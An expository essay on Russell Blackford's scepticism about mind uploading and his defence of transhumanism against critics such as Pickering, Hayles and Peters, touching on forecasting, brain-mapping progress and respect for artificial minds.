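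It is fair to say that Blackford believes people can change a great deal without dying, and that Hayles did not refute uploading. In 2008 he also treated survival as a question that working technology would not answer. It would be a mistake to attribute to him Parfit's view of what matters, Broderick's remarks about copies, or the conclusions of the philosophers whose chapters he edited. If he has said in print whether an uploaded person would survive, he most likely did so in the fourth section of his 2014 introduction.

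## Why Blackford doubts uploading but defends transhumanists

In September 2006, Blackford declared "substantial reservations" about uploading, fully conscious artificial intelligence, raising animals to higher intelligence, and producing human-animal hybrids with human-level minds. He didn't explain these reservations, but he complained that opponents of the projects often argue in ways that seem bizarre. Two years later, he similarly agreed with critics that uploading was doubtful and then attacked their arguments.

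Despite his doubts about uploading, Blackford supports research into halting ageing. Earlier that month Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, had pledged $3.5 million to the Methuselah Foundation, which Aubrey de Grey set up to find ways to halt ageing. Blackford applauded de Grey but admitted that he wasn't qualified to judge his theories. He wanted the work to get some public money too, though he thought more mainstream research on ageing might deserve it first.

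### How strong the doubt is

In *Pickering on "transhumanism"*, Blackford concedes that uploading is far-fetched and says he is sceptical about it "in various ways and for various reasons". He allows that it might not break any physical laws, or any psychophysical laws (laws connecting physical states with experiences), if such laws exist. But he thinks the theoretical and practical obstacles are so great that uploading is "off the table as a serious near-future policy option".

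This is a fairly modest judgement. If it is right, parliaments have no reason to debate voting rights for emulations next year, but somebody might still build an emulation in 2150. Blackford doesn't say how many years he means by the near future.

He doesn't list the hurdles either, though he calls it naive to think that uploading only needs more powerful hardware. Some obvious ones that a faster processor wouldn't solve are scanning the brain, working out which details of the scan matter, and turning a still picture of the wiring into a model of how each cell responds to its neighbours. The theoretical hurdles may include whether the person would survive, since Blackford describes the transfers that some transhumanists want as "alleged to be self-preserving".

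### Transhumanism without uploading

Blackford's main reply to the critics is that an argument against uploading is not an argument against transhumanism. He compares transhumanism with feminism. Many feminists reject the views of the radical feminist Andrea Dworkin, so refuting Dworkin would not refute feminism. He says critics may still argue that a bad idea has become too popular within a movement, but they have to make that case.

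Andrew Pickering's article, *Brains, Selves and Spirituality in the History of Cybernetics*, largely deserves this criticism. Pickering says he knew almost nothing about transhumanism when he was invited to speak about it, and he suspects that transhumanists have no agreed position. "For the purpose of exposition", he therefore narrows transhumanism to "cybernetic immortality", the goal of living for ever by moving one's consciousness into a computer. This would be fair if his conclusions were equally narrow, but he goes on to say that transhumanists would like to engineer practices such as meditation, hallucinogen use and tantric yoga out of existence, and that he is starting not to like transhumanism. Another reply published by Metanexus, *Transhumanism: Threat or Menace?*, points out that he cites one secondary source and nothing by a transhumanist.

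Pickering also regrets that people no longer dream of growing wings or new senses, as Olaf Stapledon did in his novel *Last and First Men*. Blackford calls this ignorance "breathtaking", because transhumanists imagine such bodies all the time. He thinks Pickering should be their ally against people who want to stop biotechnology.

The reply is less effective against Katherine Hayles. In *Wrestling with Transhumanism*, she grants that some versions of transhumanism don't depend on the assumption behind uploading. She objects more broadly that all versions take technology out of its social setting and carry over questionable parts of capitalist ideology. Blackford responds that she never shows that this is true of every version, and that many transhumanists, especially in Europe, appear to hold anti-capitalist views.

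Hayles's evidence is thin for such a general claim. She relies heavily on a passage by Max More about abolishing death and a definition by Nick Bostrom. She complains that Bostrom ignores what an end to ageing would do to population and resources, yet the second half of the definition she quotes is about studying the ramifications and dangers of these technologies. The definition doesn't show that transhumanists have actually done this, though. Blackford remembers some on an email list who seemed "heartless" about who would get access to new technology. He says that others in the movement discuss inequality earnestly, whereas Hayles says there is little discussion of access, but neither gives figures.

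Blackford repeated his complaint in a guest post, *How to avoid a spiral of nonsense; or, the transhumanists strike back* (2009). The articles he had criticised came from a workshop at Arizona State University, and he says the organisers invited no transhumanists to it. He thought many of the authors were attacking a parody assembled from a few works by Ray Kurzweil and others, though he admitted that some transhumanists may hold views close to it. He said he might now answer some of the articles differently, but he did not say which, so the remark doesn't show that he had given up his scepticism about uploading.

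The following month he answered the theologian Ted Peters in *Trite Truths About Technology* (2009). Peters had argued that transhumanists are committed to a naive doctrine of progress because they expect the future to grow out of the present without God's intervention. Blackford replied that someone can expect natural causes to produce the future and still fear that it will be worse than the present. He agreed that inventions bring trade-offs, that implants wear out and that some people will misuse new technology, but he called these truths trite and doubted that many transhumanists had overlooked them. He argued that they were no more a reason to forbid enhancement than people's inability to fly like birds had been a reason to forbid aeroplanes.

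In his reply to Peters, Blackford does not mention uploading. He defends what he calls transhumanism's essential idea, that it is desirable to use technology to enhance human capacities, within limits still to be investigated. He says he has never seen a promising argument against it.

An idea this modest is easy to defend because it rules out so little. Someone who welcomes better-than-normal vision from laser surgery already accepts part of it. A critic could fairly answer that she is interested in what makes transhumanism distinctive, and that uploading is a good example. Blackford's description of the movement in the Pickering post gives her some support, since it puts uploading second, right after enhancing and redesigning the body. She can therefore criticise uploading as a real transhumanist aspiration, as long as she doesn't claim to have refuted every transhumanist.

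### Copying more than the reasoning mind

Blackford's other reply to Pickering, that advocates of uploading mean to transfer the whole personality, is convincing. Pickering lists "the unconscious and subconscious reaches of the mind" among the things that cybernetic immortality would discard, but he names no one who has proposed discarding them.

Pickering has another argument that doesn't depend on leaving anything out. He thinks that different material set-ups produce different inner states. In one of his examples, from 1945, the neurophysiologist Grey Walter and his colleagues found that people who faced a flickering strobe light with their eyes closed saw moving, coloured patterns. The light only flashes on and off, and the patterns arise from the brain and the apparatus together. Pickering expects that life in a computer would likewise produce selves very different from present ones,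 even if the people who uploaded wanted to stay the same.

Blackford doesn't answer this point. A defender of uploading could say that people also change when they emigrate or lose their sight, and that engineers could give an emulation a familiar body and home. Pickering would still be right that uploading is a poor way to preserve a fixed human essence, but that isn't an objection for a transhumanist who wants to change.

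The whole-personality reply would not answer Hayles's older objection about information theory. If a mind is not information as the mathematician Claude Shannon defined it, copying its unconscious part as well as its conscious part would not help.

One answer to Hayles is that uploading doesn't require the mind to be information in Shannon's sense. A builder can reconstruct a bridge from drawings without thinking that the original was made of drawings. An uploader needs a description good enough to build something that does what the brain did. Hayles could then ask whether a computer running that description would replicate the mind or only simulate it, which is the earlier dispute again.

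### The trouble with forecasts

Blackford begins his introduction to the book he edited with Broderick by moving from phone apps that give moral guidance to more radical outcomes that "may not be far away". He describes how Hans Moravec predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that increasingly capable machines would soon take over culture and intelligence. In *Robot* (1999), Moravec went further and imagined "Exes", or ex-humans, seeking their destinies in space. Blackford does not say whether he believes these predictions.

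He turns instead to the chapter by Stuart Armstrong and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who examined past predictions about artificial intelligence. The forecasters had little success, and experts did barely better than non-experts. Armstrong and ÓhÉigeartaigh recommended clearer models, more testable predictions and less confidence.

If experts have a poor record of predicting when a technology will arrive, they also can't be sure that it won't arrive soon, so that record doesn't favour sceptics. Blackford's own claim that uploading was no near-future option is also a forecast, though it is safer than Moravec's because it requires only that several difficult things don't all happen quickly. Blackford seems aware that caution applies in both directions, since he adds that change can creep up on people before its implications become clear.

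His judgement of 2008 has held up well. According to Broderick's introduction, the neuroscientist Markus Diesmann believed in 2013 that within a decade exascale computers could represent the whole brain down to its individual nerve cells and synapses. Exascale computers have been running since 2022, but nobody has a wiring diagram of a human brain. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex containing about half a billion synapses, and a human brain has roughly a million times that volume. Even a complete map would leave out much of how the cells behave, and as of late 2026 nobody has emulated a human brain. Artificial intelligence has advanced much faster. AI agents now often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the leading laboratories' code. These systems aren't copies of anybody's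 brain, though AI software already helps with the mapping by tracing neurons through brain images.

### Did he become more hopeful?

Blackford sounds warmer in 2014 than in 2008. He calls his introduction "Bring on the Machines", says that people are "tantalized" by the prospect of new kinds of intelligence, and reports Koene's forecast without objection. But in 2014 he was writing as the book's editor, while in 2008 he had been arguing with critics. The introduction's last two section titles, "Contemplating the unimaginable" and "The future is coming", suit an editor introducing a book, so they are weak evidence that he had changed his mind.

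In his 2013 chapter, "The Great Transition", Blackford welcomes transhumanism but warns that some of the technologies its supporters hope for may "elude us indefinitely". He also disagrees with Martha Nussbaum, who thinks people should struggle against their limits but doubts that a life without them, such as an immortal one, would be a life for beings like us. Blackford replies that an adult's life would not have suited him when he was four or five either. He grew into it through a series of changes, and he thinks people could become posthuman in the same way, through steps that each make sense at the time.

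This argument doesn't easily extend to uploading by scan and copy. Blackford says that he is "physically and psychologically continuous" with the child he was, and a copied mind would have at most the psychological continuity. Gradual replacement of the brain fits his example better, but he doesn't discuss it in the chapter.

Blackford closes the chapter with a warning to transhumanists. He recalls that the French Revolution descended into slaughter and that forms of communism proved monstrous in practice. Some versions of transhumanism promise a heaven on earth, and he worries that these could become dogma if their followers decide that history is on their side. He welcomes transhumanists on the condition that they resist the temptation to be illiberal.

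By 2021 his main question was whether people should want radical enhancement at all. In the description of his book, the publisher suggests that the technology might arrive this century and asks whether it would be a gift or "a poisoned chalice". Blackford was still wary of prediction. He opens his article from the same year by saying that people expect technology to define the future but can't predict or imagine what that future will be like.

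### Respect for made minds

Blackford doubts uploading, but not because he prefers what is natural. In the same 2006 post, he answered what Wikipedia's article on transhumanism called the "Frankenstein argument", that biotechnology would blur the line between humans and artefacts and might produce monsters or slaves. He pointed out that he would probably have died decades earlier if surgeons hadn't removed his appendix when he was a child. This made his survival partly artificial, but it had no bearing on how anyone should treat him. He based respect on the capacities for suffering and reason, and added that people's tendency to bond with one another might be another ground for it.

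He drew a related distinction in his June 2008 reply to Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who had claimed that people who reshape themselves must first reduce themselves to objects. Blackford answered that "object" can mean either something that one can act on and change, or something that lacks sentience, reason and the ability to reflect on its own values. A person who drinks coffee to wake up treats herself as an object only in the first sense.

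One could infer that a conscious machine or an upload would deserve the same respect, but Blackford doesn't say so in these posts. His examples include IVF children, clones and embryos. He also opposes creating unique non-human persons, such as "pig-men", because this risks condemning them to alienation and loneliness. The first conscious machine might be just as lonely, and this may have been one of his reservations about building one. An upload would at least begin with memories of a family, though the family might not accept it.
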